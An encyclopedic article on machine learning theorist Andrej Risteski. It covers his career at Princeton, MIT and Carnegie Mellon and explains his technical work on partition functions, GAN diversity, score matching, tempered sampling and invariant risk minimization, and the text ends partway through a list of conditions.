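# Andrej Risteski: career and research in machine learning theory

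## Career at Princeton, MIT and Carnegie Mellon

Andrej Risteski works on the theory of machine learning, in which programs learn their behaviour from data. He is an associate professor in the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, which he joined after a doctorate at Princeton and a research fellowship at MIT. Most of his papers contain proofs about when a learning method works, how much data or computing time it needs, and when it must fail. The methods include generative models (used in image generators), techniques for handling data that differs from the training data, language models, and neural networks that solve the equations of physics.

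### What a theorist of machine learning does

Much machine learning research is experimental. A team builds a system, runs it on a standard test and reports the score. A theorist instead starts with a simplified mathematical description of where the data come from and proves what a method can or cannot do with such data. No real dataset fits the description exactly, so the theorist then has to check whether real systems behave the same way.

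Risteski's doctoral dissertation, *New Techniques for Learning and Inference in Bayesian Models* (2017), uses one such description, the noisy-OR network. Each patient has each disease with some fixed probability. A disease that is present may or may not trigger a given symptom, and the symptom appears if at least one disease triggers it. The learner sees the symptoms of many patients but never the diseases. The question is whether an algorithm can work out from these records, in a reasonable time, which diseases cause which symptoms. Hospital records don't match this model exactly, but the model makes the question precise enough for a proof to settle it.

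A few terms recur in all of this work. Suppose the data are labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), say photographs and the names of the animals in them. The usual assumption is that they are independent draws from a single probability distribution P, the training distribution. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how badly a predictor f does on one example. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the formal name for ordinary training, chooses the f that makes the average loss on the training data,

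(1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

as small as possible. Users care about the loss on new examples. If those also come from P, and if the set of candidate predictors is not too rich for the amount of data, the training average is close to the expected loss on new examples, and classical theory bounds the gap. If the new examples come from some other distribution Q, that argument gives no guarantee. Researchers call this situation distribution shift.

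A generative model is a model of a probability distribution from which a user can draw new examples. It gives every possible data point x a probability p_θ(x), where θ stands for the adjustable parameters. An image generator is one, and so is a language model, which gives a probability to each possible next word. In the dissertation Risteski split the work on such models into two tasks. Learning means finding the parameters that best explain the raw data. Inference means answering questions about a model one already has, for example how likely a disease is given certain symptoms. (Engineers also use "inference" for simply running a trained model, and Risteski's later papers use it in that sense too.)

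The standard way to learn a generative model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the θ that makes the observed data most probable. This is ERM with −log p_θ(x) as the loss. As the data grow without limit, the estimate converges to the true parameters, and no other estimator with that property has a smaller squared error in the long run. But when the model has hidden variables, like the diseases above, finding the best θ is typically NP-hard if an adversary may pick the data, which means that no known algorithm handles every case in a practical time. Yet practitioners fit these models every day. Theorists get around the hardness by adding assumptions that exclude the adversary's cases, then proving that an algorithm succeeds. The choice of assumptions matters because a theorem with unrealistic ones may be correct but useless.

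In *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate images by transforming random noise step by step. Steering a diffusion model means biasing its output towards images that score well on some reward. For example, given a blurred photograph b and a known blurring operation A, a natural reward for a candidate image x is −‖Ax − b‖²/(2σ²), where σ is the level of noise in the photograph. This reward is highest when x, once blurred, matches b. Earlier papers had shown that steering with such rewards is computationally intractable in general, though one of them found that it becomes tractable when σ is small enough. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi proved that the problem stays intractable even when the reward depends on a single direction in the space of images. They also gave an algorithm for linear rewards and extended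 it to some quadratic rewards that curve upwards instead of downwards. Their hardness result implies that no steering method will be both fast and accurate for every model and downward-curving reward, so a method that does well must rely on special properties of its model or its reward.

### Princeton and MIT

Risteski earned a bachelor's degree and a doctorate in computer science at Princeton, according to FINKI, the computer science faculty of the university in Skopje. The dissertation, dated 2017, lists Sanjeev Arora as adviser, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project gives the same year and adviser. Arora is a theoretical computer scientist who became known for work in computational complexity before turning to machine learning. In the acknowledgements, Risteski called Arora's approach to choosing problems "life-changing" and credited it with many of the papers in the dissertation.

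Those papers gave guarantees for algorithms that practitioners already used or wanted, mainly for fitting models with hidden variables and for estimating partition functions, the sums that turn unnormalized weights into probabilities. The first, written with Pranjal Awasthi, appeared in 2015 and dealt with topic models, which are models of the subjects that run through a collection of documents. ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine learning conferences and journals, has 70 entries for Risteski from 2015 to 2026, some of them workshop versions of the same paper. Risteski wrote only one of them alone, the 2016 paper on partition functions that became part of the dissertation's last chapter.

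After Princeton, Risteski became the inaugural Norbert Wiener Research Fellow at MIT, a joint post between applied mathematics and the Institute for Data, Systems, and Society (IDSS), which houses the university's statistics centre. According to a recent MIT call for applicants, *Norbert Wiener Postdoctoral Fellowship in Statistics* (2025), fellows do independent research in statistics and lead activities within the institute, and the centre matches each of them with a faculty member. The terms may have been different for the first fellow. Ankur Moitra, an MIT mathematics professor who works on algorithms with provable guarantees for machine learning, lists Risteski among his former postdocs on *Ankur Moitra's homepage*. The two have continued to publish together because of their shared research interests.

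### Carnegie Mellon

Risteski joined Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department as an assistant professor. He was still listed under that title in *Office Hours* (2024), a biography from ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, and in the notice for a talk at Berkeley in March 2025. By November 2025, Columbia University's *Machine Learning and AI Seminar Series* (2025) listed him as an associate professor, so the promotion probably took effect during 2025. Several undated online biographies, including FINKI's, still give the older rank.

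Three grants, whose project titles Yale FDS (Yale's institute for the foundations of data science) gives in full, have paid for part of the work:

- A CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds "Theoretical Foundations of Modern Machine Learning Paradigms: Generative and Out-of-Distribution". CAREER awards are five-year grants for faculty near the start of their careers, as Washington State University explained in WSU's *Nghia Hoang receives NSF CAREER award for AI research*, about another recipient.
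- An Amazon Research Award went to "Causal + Deep Out-of-Distribution Learning". These awards are smaller. Aupperlee, writing for Carnegie Mellon about the 2020 round, described each as support for a year's work by one or two graduate students or postdocs, with access to Amazon's public datasets and its machine learning tools.
- NSF award IIS-2211907 funds "Foundations of Self-Supervised Learning Through the Lens of Probabilistic Generative Models". In self-supervised learning the training task comes from the data themselves, without human labels: hide a word in a sentence, say, and have the model guess it.

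"Out-of-distribution" in the first two titles is short for out-of-distribution generalization, which means predicting well on data from a different distribution than the training data.

### Collaborators

Risteski did nearly all of this work jointly, and his co-authors can be grouped roughly by subject. With Arora, he studied what neural networks can represent and learn about a distribution. In a 2018 paper, he, Arora and Yi Zhang examined whether generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn the distribution of their training data. In a GAN, one network generates fake examples and a second classifies examples as real or fake.

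Risteski's collaboration with Moitra has grown most in recent years. Moitra's publication list has four joint conference papers since 2023, on fitting generative models, on neural networks for graphs, on language models and on steering diffusion models. Dhruv Rohatgi, one of Moitra's doctoral students, is a co-author of all four. Frederic Koehler, who took a doctorate under Moitra and the probabilist Elchanan Mossel, is now an assistant professor of statistics at the University of Chicago. Koehler and Risteski published five conference papers together between 2019 and 2023, most of them on generative models and sampling from difficult distributions.

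Pradeep Ravikumar is a professor in Risteski's own department, with recent interests that, according to Sched, run to combining statistical learning with symbolic and causal methods. Ravikumar and Risteski supervised two doctoral students together. One was Elan Rosenfeld, who finished in 2024 and with whom they wrote a series of papers on distribution shift, including a much-discussed critique of a method named invariant risk minimization. The other was Bingbin Liu. Liu (2025), in *CV Bingbin Liu Dec 2025*, gives the dates of the doctorate as 2019 to 2024 and a current postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard's Kempner Institute. Liu's papers with Risteski deal mostly with self-supervised learning and, later, with what one can and cannot read off the inner workings of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. (The Mathematics Genealogy Project still lists no students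 for Risteski, so its entry is out of date.)

Yuchen Li and Tanya Marwah were also frequent co-authors of Risteski's in the Carnegie Mellon years, though the evidence is their joint papers and does not name him as their adviser. Li has written with Risteski since 2022, first on self-supervised learning and then on language models, studying how transformers learn topics and how a second program that checks unfinished answers can help a model write better ones. Marwah works on neural networks for partial differential equations (PDEs), which describe heat, waves and fluids. She belonged to Zachary Lipton's ACMI Lab, and Marwah, Lipton and Risteski published their first paper on the subject in 2021. Marwah and Risteski's most recent joint paper, *CodePDE* (2026), uses a language model to write code that solves PDEs.

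### Risteski's account of the work

The official biographies describe Risteski's aim as a principled mathematical understanding of the statistical and algorithmic problems in modern machine learning. He was more specific in the abstract of his Berkeley talk of 13 March 2025, which Bay Area Science reprinted in *Theoretical perspectives on modern machine learning paradigms* (2025). Over the past decade, he noted, generative models have gone through several types and their training and use have become more complex, machine learning has moved into scientific computing, and people have begun to deploy trained models in situations very unlike the ones they were trained for. Risteski argued that well-chosen mathematics can suggest new algorithms, explain the failure modes of existing methods and help engineers decide what to build.

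Most of that talk was about the first of these promises and focused on score-based losses, a family of training objectives for diffusion models and related models. These losses use the gradient of the log-probability and so avoid the partition function. Risteski announced a "surprising connection" between designing a fast algorithm for drawing examples from a model and designing a loss that lets a model learn well from limited data. He discussed the failure modes under distribution shift, for which he promised in the abstract "mathematical sandboxes", small artificial settings in which one can prove exactly where a method breaks.

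In a talk at Columbia on 21 November 2025, Risteski argued that theory can guide engineers in designing neural networks for scientific problems. He mainly argued that theory had led to useful design changes that current benchmarks do not suggest, because scientific benchmarks are much less mature than those for images or language. For example, adding an explicit memory to a network that predicts how a physical system changes over time makes almost no difference when the network receives the full state of the system, but a large difference when it receives only part of it, as one would expect from an older theory in physics. Similarly, letting a network that processes graphs store information on the links provably helps when the graph has hubs or bottlenecks and the network's memory and depth are limited. Risteski said that the standard benchmarks would not detect this benefit.

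If he is right about the benchmarks, theory is achieving something there that would have taken longer by experiment. But his claim is also harder to check, because when the usual tests do not show an improvement, the theorist has to design a new test as well as prove the theorem. It is not yet clear how many practical problems resemble that test.

A search found no public statements by Risteski on AI risk, alignment or governance. The Learning Theory Alliance, a mentoring network for researchers in the field, had announced him as a participant in its workshop for 20 November 2025, but the search found no record of remarks by him there.

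## Probabilistic inference and generative models

Much of Risteski's research, from the dissertation to the papers with Koehler, is about one obstacle. It is often easy to write down a weight w(x) for every possible data point x, large for plausible points and small for implausible ones. Turning the weights into probabilities means dividing by their total:

p(x) = w(x) / Z, with Z = Σₓ w(x).

Z is the partition function (an integral when x is continuous). For 100 variables with two values each, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, so no computer can add it up term by term. One can compute how much likelier x is than y without Z, because the ratio w(x)/w(y) doesn't involve it. But maximum likelihood requires the probabilities themselves. A change of parameters that raises the weights of the observed data may raise all the other weights too, so one has to know Z to determine whether the data became more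 probable.

### Bounding the partition function

Variational methods replace the sum with an optimization problem. For any distribution q over the same points,

log Z ≥ E_q[log w(x)] + H(q),

where E_q is the average under q and H(q) = −Σ q(x) log q(x) is the entropy, a measure of how spread out q is. The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to p, which is never negative and is zero only when q = p. So log Z is exactly the maximum of the right-hand side over all distributions q. The identity goes back to the physicist Gibbs.

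For example, suppose two spins x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1, have weight exp(x₁x₂), which makes them more likely to agree. Then Z = 2e + 2/e ≈ 6.172 and log Z ≈ 1.820. The best q is p itself, under which the spins agree 88% of the time. Its average log-weight is 0.762 and its entropy is 1.058, which add up to log Z. With many spins, nobody can search over all distributions, so practitioners usually search only those in which the variables are independent. For two independent spins, the best choice makes each spin +1 or −1 with equal probability, giving an average log-weight of 0 and an entropy of 2 log 2 ≈ 1.386. This estimate of log Z is too low by 0.434, and in a larger problem the user would have no way of knowing the size of the error.

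Risteski (2016), in *How to calculate partition functions using convex programming hierarchies*, instead enlarged the set of candidates, which gives an upper bound. The candidates are tables of probabilities for every group of up to k variables, required only to agree where they overlap. They need not come from any real distribution. With k = 2, for example, the tables can make each pair among three spins always opposite, which is impossible for three actual spins. The requirements are linear, so a computer can optimize over the tables. This is the Sherali–Adams hierarchy, and larger k gives a tighter bound. The Lasserre hierarchy adds further constraints that are still convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a local optimum.

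A collection of tables has no overall entropy, so Risteski needed a substitute. He used the entropy of a small set S of variables plus the entropy of each remaining variable given S, which treats the remaining variables as independent once S is known. This sum is never below the true entropy, and it keeps the problem convex. In the two-spin example, an empty S gives a bound of 1 + 1.386 = 2.386, while putting one spin in S gives the exact value, 1.820.

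To show that the bound is close to log Z, the proof converts the optimal tables back into a real distribution without losing much. This works when fixing a few variables removes most of the correlation among the others. Risteski proved it for two kinds of Ising model, in which n spins have weight exp(Σ J_ij x_i x_j):

- In a dense model, no coupling J_ij is more than 1/Δ times the average size. The method finds log Z to within εJ_T, where J_T is the total size of the couplings, in time n^O(1/(Δε²)).
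- In a model of low threshold rank, every spin has the same total coupling J′ and the matrix of coupling sizes has few large eigenvalues. The error is at most εnJ′, and the running time depends on how many eigenvalues exceed a threshold of order ε².

Some restriction is unavoidable, since approximating Z for arbitrary couplings is NP-hard. Earlier guarantees mostly relied on correlations that fade with distance, whereas this argument relies on local correlations that spread through the whole system. Its weakness is the error of εJ_T in log Z, which is a factor of e^(εJ_T) in Z. Approximating Z to within a constant factor would require an ε so small that the time bound became exponential. In a 2022 paper with Koehler and Holden Lee, Risteski returned to these models and combined variational methods with random sampling.

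In some models Z barely changes, so one can treat it as a constant. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, used this to explain word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. They assumed that a hidden topic vector c drifts slowly over a unit sphere over the course of a text, and that word w appears with probability exp(⟨c, v_w⟩)/Z_c, where v_w is the word's vector. If the word vectors point in all directions about equally, Z_c is nearly the same for almost every c. Averaging over c then gives log p(w, w′) ≈ ‖v_w + v_w′‖²/(2d) − 2 log Z for two neighbouring words and log p(w) ≈ ‖v_w‖²/(2d) − log Z for one, where d is the dimension. Subtracting log p(w) and log p(w′) from log p(w, w′) gives log [p(w, w′)/(p(w)p(w′))] ≈ ⟨v_w, v_w′⟩/d. The left side is pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, and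 engineers had already noticed that inner products approximate it. The error can be as large as the quantity itself, so the formula describes the general pattern better than it describes any particular pair.

### Models that avoid the partition function

A GAN trains its generator to turn random numbers into images that fool the second network, the discriminator. It never computes a probability, so it doesn't need Z, but it also has no likelihood with which to check the fit. The generator may produce sharp faces but only a small range of them, a failure called mode collapse. Arora and others had shown in 2017 that the training objective does not necessarily prevent this. With a discriminator of size n, the objective can come within ε of its best value even when the generator produces only about n log n/ε² different images.

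*Do GANs learn the distribution?* (Arora, Risteski and Zhang, ICLR 2018) proposed a way to estimate how many different images a real GAN can produce. The test is based on the birthday paradox, that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. More generally, with N equally likely outcomes, a duplicate becomes likely after about √N draws. So if a batch of s generated images probably contains a duplicate, the generator's support (the set of images it can produce) has about s² images. Exact duplicates are rare, so a program selects the 20 most similar pairs in the batch and a person checks them for near-duplicates.

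The published batch sizes come from an earlier note, Arora and Zhang's *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017). They trained GANs on CelebA, a set of just over 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For DCGAN, a standard design at the time, a batch of about 400 faces had at least an even chance of containing a duplicate, which suggests a support of at most 160,000. For ALI, which also trains an encoder to map images back to random numbers, the batch had to be about 1,000 faces, which suggests a support of at most a million. For the 2018 paper, the overview *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) gives supports of 640,000 and one million, which would put the smaller batch at about 800. Arora and Zhang also trained a single GAN on small, labelled pictures of ten classes of objects and animals, and its diversity varied by class. Duplicates became likely at a batch size of about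 500 for aeroplanes but only 50 for cars or frogs. The duplicates did not resemble their nearest training images, so the GANs were not simply memorizing. Diversity grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off, much as the theory had predicted.

The test cannot measure the support when the probabilities are very uneven. If a generator produces one image 10% of the time and otherwise never repeats itself, 20 draws will probably include a duplicate, although the support is enormous. Arora and Zhang argued that such unevenness would itself be a fault. A generator that passes may still have learned the wrong distribution, such as one with far too few old people. The test also needs sharp images, and it failed on the blurry output of variational autoencoders, an older type of generator. A million faces is few compared with all possible faces, but it is five times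 the training set. Webster (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, took the result as a crude sign that the support was quite large.

In the theoretical half of the 2018 paper, Arora and colleagues proved that adding an encoder, as ALI does, doesn't rule out mode collapse either. Soon afterwards, however, Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018) showed in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* that a GAN can learn the distribution from a reasonable amount of data if its discriminators are good at telling apart the distributions its generator can produce.

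Normalizing flows avoid computing Z but still give the likelihood. A flow passes Gaussian noise through a network of invertible layers, and the change-of-variables formula from calculus gives the exact density of every output. Requiring invertibility limits what each layer can do. In 2021 Risteski wrote a paper with Koehler and Viraj Mehta on how depth and conditioning affect what flows can represent. A badly conditioned flow stretches some directions far more than others, which causes numerical trouble. Another 2021 paper, with Lee, Chirag Pabbaraju and Anish Sevekari, was about approximating general distributions with well-conditioned flows. With Koehler, Mehta and Chenghui Zhou, Risteski also studied how variational autoencoders, which train on a lower bound of the kind described above, behave when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface.

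### Sampling from several modes

A random walk can draw examples from p using only the weights, without computing Z. Langevin dynamics, the most common choice for continuous data, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction where log w(x) rises fastest and adds Gaussian noise. The walk ends up distributed as p, but the time this takes, called the mixing time, can be very long. If p has two peaks, or modes, with almost no probability between them, the walk stays near the one where it started for a time that grows exponentially with the distance between them.

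In *Beyond Log-concavity*, published at NeurIPS 2018, Rong Ge, Lee and Risteski analysed simulated tempering, a remedy that practitioners already used. It adds a temperature to the state of the walk. The distribution is p at the lowest temperature and flatter at high temperatures, where the walk crosses easily between modes. The algorithm occasionally proposes a move to a neighbouring temperature and accepts or rejects it so that the samples at each temperature stay correct. That decision depends on the partition functions of the tempered distributions, so the algorithm estimates them one temperature at a time, starting from the highest.

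The original theorem covered mixtures of Gaussians with the same spherical shape. In *Simulated Tempering Langevin Monte Carlo II* (2018), Ge, Lee and Risteski extended it to mixtures of other single-peaked distributions that all have the same shape. The running time is polynomial in the dimension, the distance between the modes and the inverse of the smallest component's weight. They also showed that the shapes must match, because no algorithm given only the weights and their gradients can achieve the same robust guarantee in polynomial time if the covariances of two Gaussians differ by even a constant factor.

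### Learning without the partition function

Noise-contrastive estimation learns a model by training a classifier to separate the data from artificial noise drawn from a known distribution. The best classifier depends on the ratio of the data density to the noise density, so one can recover the data density from it and fit log Z as another parameter. If the noise looks nothing like the data, the classifier can separate them easily and the model learns little. Bingbin Liu, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski studied the shape of the classification loss as a function of the parameters, and how to make it easier to minimize, in an ICLR 2022 paper. Risteski later studied the pitfalls of using Gaussian noise with other co-authors.

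Score matching, which the statistician Aapo Hyvärinen proposed in 2005, needs no noise. The score of a density is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the data point, ∇ₓ log p(x). If the model is q(x) = w(x)/Z, then log q(x) = log w(x) − log Z. Since Z is the same for every x, its gradient is zero and the score of q is just ∇ₓ log w(x). The loss compares this with the score of the data distribution p:

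½ E_p‖∇ log p(x) − ∇ log q(x)‖².

The score of the data is unknown, but integration by parts removes it. Up to a constant that does not depend on the model, the loss equals

E_p[½‖∇ log q(x)‖² + Δ log q(x)],

where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives. One estimates this by averaging over the data. Suppose the model is w(x) = exp(−λx²/2) for a single number x. The score is −λx and the second derivative is −λ, so the loss is ½λ² times the average of x², minus λ. It is smallest when λ is one over the average of x², which is also the maximum likelihood answer.

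The two methods don't always agree so well. Koehler, Heckett and Risteski (2022), in *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching*, later an ICLR 2023 paper, asked how much more data score matching needs. Their answer depends on the Poincaré constant of the distribution, the smallest number C for which

Var(f) ≤ C · E‖∇f(x)‖²

holds for every smooth function f. If the data form one compact cloud, a function can't vary much without having steep slopes where there are data, so C is small. With two distant clouds, f can be 0 on one and 1 on the other and do all its climbing in the empty space between them. Its variance is then large while the average squared slope is almost zero, so C is huge. C also sets the pace of Langevin dynamics, whose distance from the target (in chi-squared divergence) shrinks like e^(−2t/C) with time t.

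Koehler and colleagues studied exponential families, a broad class of models in which log w(x) is linear in the parameters. They proved that, with enough data, the largest error variance of score matching is at most 2C² times the square of the largest error variance of maximum likelihood, times a factor that depends on how smooth the model is. So when C is small and the model is smooth, score matching loses little accuracy compared with maximum likelihood. They also proved a converse. In an example with modes near −a and +a, they added one parameter that shifts probability from one mode to the other. The variance of score matching in some direction was then at least a constant times e^(a²/8) times that of maximum likelihood. Going from a = 4 to a = 8 multiplies this lower bound by about 400, and the extra data needed for equal accuracy grows with it.

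The reason is that the score, the slope of log p, is local. A mixture that puts half its probability on each of two modes and one that splits it 90 to 10 have almost identical scores near either mode. The scores differ only in the gap between the modes, where there are almost no data, so the two mixtures have almost the same loss. Koehler and colleagues saw this when they trained a small neural network on two well-separated Gaussians. The network reproduced the shape of each one almost perfectly but got their relative weights wrong.

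When Koehler and colleagues removed the parameter that shifts probability between the modes, score matching did nearly as well as maximum likelihood on the same data, so distant modes alone don't cause the failure. But a flexible neural network can nearly always represent such a shift, so the bad case is the relevant one for modern generative models. Score matching can also do badly with a single mode if the log-density oscillates quickly. However, Pabbaraju, Risteski and others found a natural exponential family, built from polynomials, for which maximum likelihood is computationally intractable and score matching is about as accurate.

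### Fitting the loss to the sampler

Since the same constant limits both sampling and learning, a trick that speeds up a sampler might also improve a loss. Qin and Risteski (2023), in *Fit Like You Sample*, a COLT 2024 paper, proved that this works for a broad class of random processes. Take a variant of Langevin dynamics that moves at different speeds in different directions, as set by a matrix D(x). The corresponding loss is

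½ E_p‖√D(x) (∇ log p(x) − ∇ log q(x))‖².

The proof is based on how sharply this loss curves around the true parameters, because a flat loss gives imprecise estimates. Let g(x) be the rate at which log q(x) changes as the parameters move in a given direction. The curvature in that direction is the average of ‖√D ∇g‖², which is at least Var(g)/C by the Poincaré inequality for this process. Var(g) is the Fisher information, which determines the precision of maximum likelihood. A process that mixes fast has a small C, so its loss curves sharply and the estimator uses the data efficiently.

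Qin and Risteski then applied this to tempering. They let the walk change its noise level as well as its position. At higher levels, more Gaussian noise blurs the distribution and fills the gaps between modes. The corresponding loss matches scores at many noise levels at once. It closely resembles annealed score matching, which Yang Song and Stefano Ermon had introduced in 2019 on intuitive grounds and which led to today's diffusion models. For mixtures of Gaussians with a shared covariance, the Poincaré constant with tempering is polynomial in the dimension and the spread of the means, and doesn't depend on the number of components. For plain score matching, it is exponential in the separation of the means.

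Qin and Risteski gave the first formal proof that annealing reduces the amount of data needed. Their bound is very loose as a practical estimate because it grows with the 22nd power of the diameter of the region that holds the means, so doubling the diameter multiplies the bound by about four million. The full theorem also assumes that only the means are unknown, although they expected it to extend to unknown weights and covariances.

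### Later work on diffusion models

*DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* (Chewi, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) proved that a diffusion-style loss can match maximum likelihood exactly, a question both earlier papers had left open. Denoising diffusion models add more and more noise to each example and fit the score at every stage. Summed over all the stages, the loss for an example x is −log q(x), plus a known constant and an error that vanishes as the noising process runs longer. Minimizing this sum is therefore almost the same as maximizing the likelihood, and with unlimited data the two methods' estimates have exactly the same error covariance, under roughly the conditions that maximum likelihood already needs.

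That theorem applies only in the limit of infinite data and does not show how the noise helps with separated modes. *Diffusion-based Denoising Beats Vanilla Score Matching in Parameter Estimation* (Lütke Schwienhorst, Klein and Lederer, 2026) addresses both points for a mixture of two Gaussians with known means and unknown weights. It builds on the analysis by Koehler, Heckett and Risteski to prove error bounds for finite samples. The bound for plain score matching gets worse as the Gaussians move apart, but the bound for the diffusion version need not, provided the noising process runs long enough. In work on sampling, Koehler and Thuy-Duong Vuong showed that Langevin dynamics can handle several modes without having to find them by itself if it starts from real data points and stops early.

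Chewi and colleagues also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no computationally efficient algorithm can estimate the scores of general Gaussian mixtures, in which the components may have different covariances. For such data, the diffusion loss can be intractable to minimize, even though it is statistically efficient and avoids the partition function.

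## Learning under distribution shift

The guarantees for score matching and maximum likelihood assume that the training data come from the distribution the user cares about. Between 2020 and 2022, Risteski and Elan Rosenfeld wrote four papers, three of them with Pradeep Ravikumar, about cases where this assumption fails.

A standard example is a program that learns to tell cows from camels. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, the background colour predicts the label well, and the program may fail on a cow on a beach. A single set of such photographs does not show whether to rely on the background or the animal, since both predict the label. If the photographs come from several labelled sources, called environments or domains, such as different countries, the link between grass and cows may vary between environments, while the link between a cow's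 shape and its label stays the same. Domain generalization tries to use such differences to predict well in an environment missing from the training data.

### Invariant risk minimization

Martin Arjovsky and three co-authors proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019. They split a predictor into a featurizer Φ, which turns the input into features, and a linear classifier β on top. If Rᵉ(Φ, β) is the average loss in environment e, and there are E training environments, IRM solves

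minimize (1/E) Σₑ Rᵉ(Φ, β), subject to β ∈ argmin_b Rᵉ(Φ, b) for every e.

Without the constraint, this problem is empirical risk minimization (ERM). The constraint requires one classifier to be optimal in every environment. A classifier that relies on background colour should violate it, because the best weight on background colour differs between countries. The constrained problem is hard to solve, so in practice engineers add to the loss a penalty, λ‖∇_β Rᵉ(Φ, β)‖², which is zero when β is optimal in environment e.

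Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an ICLR 2021 paper, gave the first formal analysis of IRM for classification. They assumed that the data arise as follows:

- The label y is +1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise.
- The invariant features z_c are Gaussian with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c², which are the same in every environment.
- The environmental features z_e are Gaussian with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², which depend on the environment.
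- The learner sees only x = f(z_c, z_e), where f mixes the features without losing information.

The target is the optimal invariant predictor, which recovers z_c, gives it the weight 2μ_c/σ_c², and ignores z_e. Its error is the same in every environment, however much the environments differ.

Suppose f and Φ are linear, there are d environmental features, and the data from each environment is unlimited. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, apart from degenerate cases, the optimal invariant predictor is the best solution of the IRM problem if and only if there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, some other predictor satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss.

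An example with two environments shows why. All variances are 1 and the environmental means are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a different feature predicts the label in each environment. The projection of z_e on the direction (1, 1)/√2 has mean y/√2 and variance 1 in both environments. The best weight on a Gaussian feature is twice its mean divided by its variance, which is √2 in both, so the projection passes IRM's test. The example also has one invariant feature, with mean y and variance 1, and the two labels are equally common. The invariant feature alone gives 84% accuracy. Adding the projection raises accuracy to 89% in both training environments, so the predictor that uses both is the better solution.

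In a test environment with mean (−1, −1), the projection's correlation with the label reverses. On average, the projection exactly cancels the invariant feature, and accuracy falls to 50%. A third training environment would have prevented this if its mean were off the line through (1, 0) and (0, 1), because no direction would then have the same best weight in all three environments.

Each additional environment removes one degree of freedom in this way, but a photograph may have thousands of incidental features, and the usual benchmarks have four to six domains. With d environments or fewer, Rosenfeld and colleagues found a predictor that satisfies the constraint using *only* environmental features. It outperforms the invariant predictor whenever the combined environmental signal is stronger than the invariant signal.

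### The non-linear case

When f and Φ can be non-linear, more than d environments no longer help by themselves. The proof builds a predictor that is almost indistinguishable from the invariant one on the training data. In high dimensions, Gaussian data with unit variance lie about √d from their mean, so a ball of radius √(εd) around each training mean, with ε a little above 1, contains nearly all the training data. The featurizer outputs only z_c inside the balls and both z_c and z_e outside them, where the classifier on top is the one ERM would choose.

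On the training data this predictor differs from the invariant one on at most a fraction

p = exp(−d · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8)

of examples. For d = 1,000 and ε = 1.5, p is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The IRM penalty shrinks like p², so it is practically zero, and on the rare exceptions the ERM classifier has the lower loss.

Now take a test environment whose mean is at least (√ε + δ)√d from every training mean and its mirror image. Nearly all its data fall outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like ERM on all but a fraction q = 2E·e^(−δ²)/(√π·δ) of them. With ten training environments and δ = 3, q is about 0.0005. If the test mean also points far enough in the opposite direction to the training means, the error rate is more than 0.975 − q. The figure arises because the conditions put the average score at least two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and a Gaussian score then lands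 on the right side less than 2.5% of the time. (The bound also assumes that the training environments are similar enough for ERM's weights to work reasonably well in each.)

Rosenfeld and colleagues extended the results to several successors of IRM, including one that penalizes differences in loss between environments. They concluded that these methods offer no fundamental improvement over ERM in this setting. If the training environments covered the space of possible environments, the invariant predictor would be safe, but then ERM should do well too.

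### Objections and later results

The non-linear theorem proves that a bad solution exists and looks nearly optimal, but not that training finds it. Gradient descent may never produce a function as odd as a featurizer that changes its behaviour at the edge of a ball. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) also pointed out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the featurizer can in effect memorize them.

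Some evidence suggests that real networks exploit such gaps. In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) coloured handwritten digits so that the colour gave a strong hint about which of two training domains an image came from. The digit's shape predicted the label 75% of the time. But one class made up 90% of the first domain and only 10% of the second, so a network that knew the domain could predict the label with 90% accuracy. Features that encode the domain never overlap between domains, so IRM's constraint has nothing to compare. IRM's test accuracy dropped sharply once the colours revealed enough about the domain. Guo and colleagues improved it by adding a second penalty that makes the features of each class overlap across domains. However, they designed the dataset to expose the problem, and IRM works on Arjovsky and co-authors'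 original coloured digits.

The non-linear proof works for any distribution concentrated around its mean, so the Gaussian assumption is less of a weakness than it seems. Unlimited data, if anything, favours IRM, because with a finite sample every estimated correlation is slightly off, and there may be no useful feature on which one classifier is exactly optimal in every environment. When Kamath and colleagues changed the probabilities in three environments by at most 0.005, the linear form of IRM, which had found an invariant predictor before the change, found only one that always outputs zero.

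They also found a failure that does not depend on Gaussian data or on having too few environments. The input is two bits. The first bit agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment, while the second agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. In the test environment, the second bit agrees only 10% of the time, and the squared loss was 0.18 for the exact form of IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the linear form of IRM used in practice. The linear form checks only whether rescaling the output could lower the loss, and some predictors that depend on the second bit pass that check. Adding more environments of the same kind did not help. But in experiments with neural networks on a coloured-digit version of this problem, practical IRM did about as well as ERM.

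The most general positive result is by Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They proved, without assuming linear or Gaussian data, that IRM's solution minimizes the worst-case loss over all environments if four conditions hold:

- Every invariance that holds across the training environments holds across all environments.
- The training data cover all possible values of the invariant part of the input.
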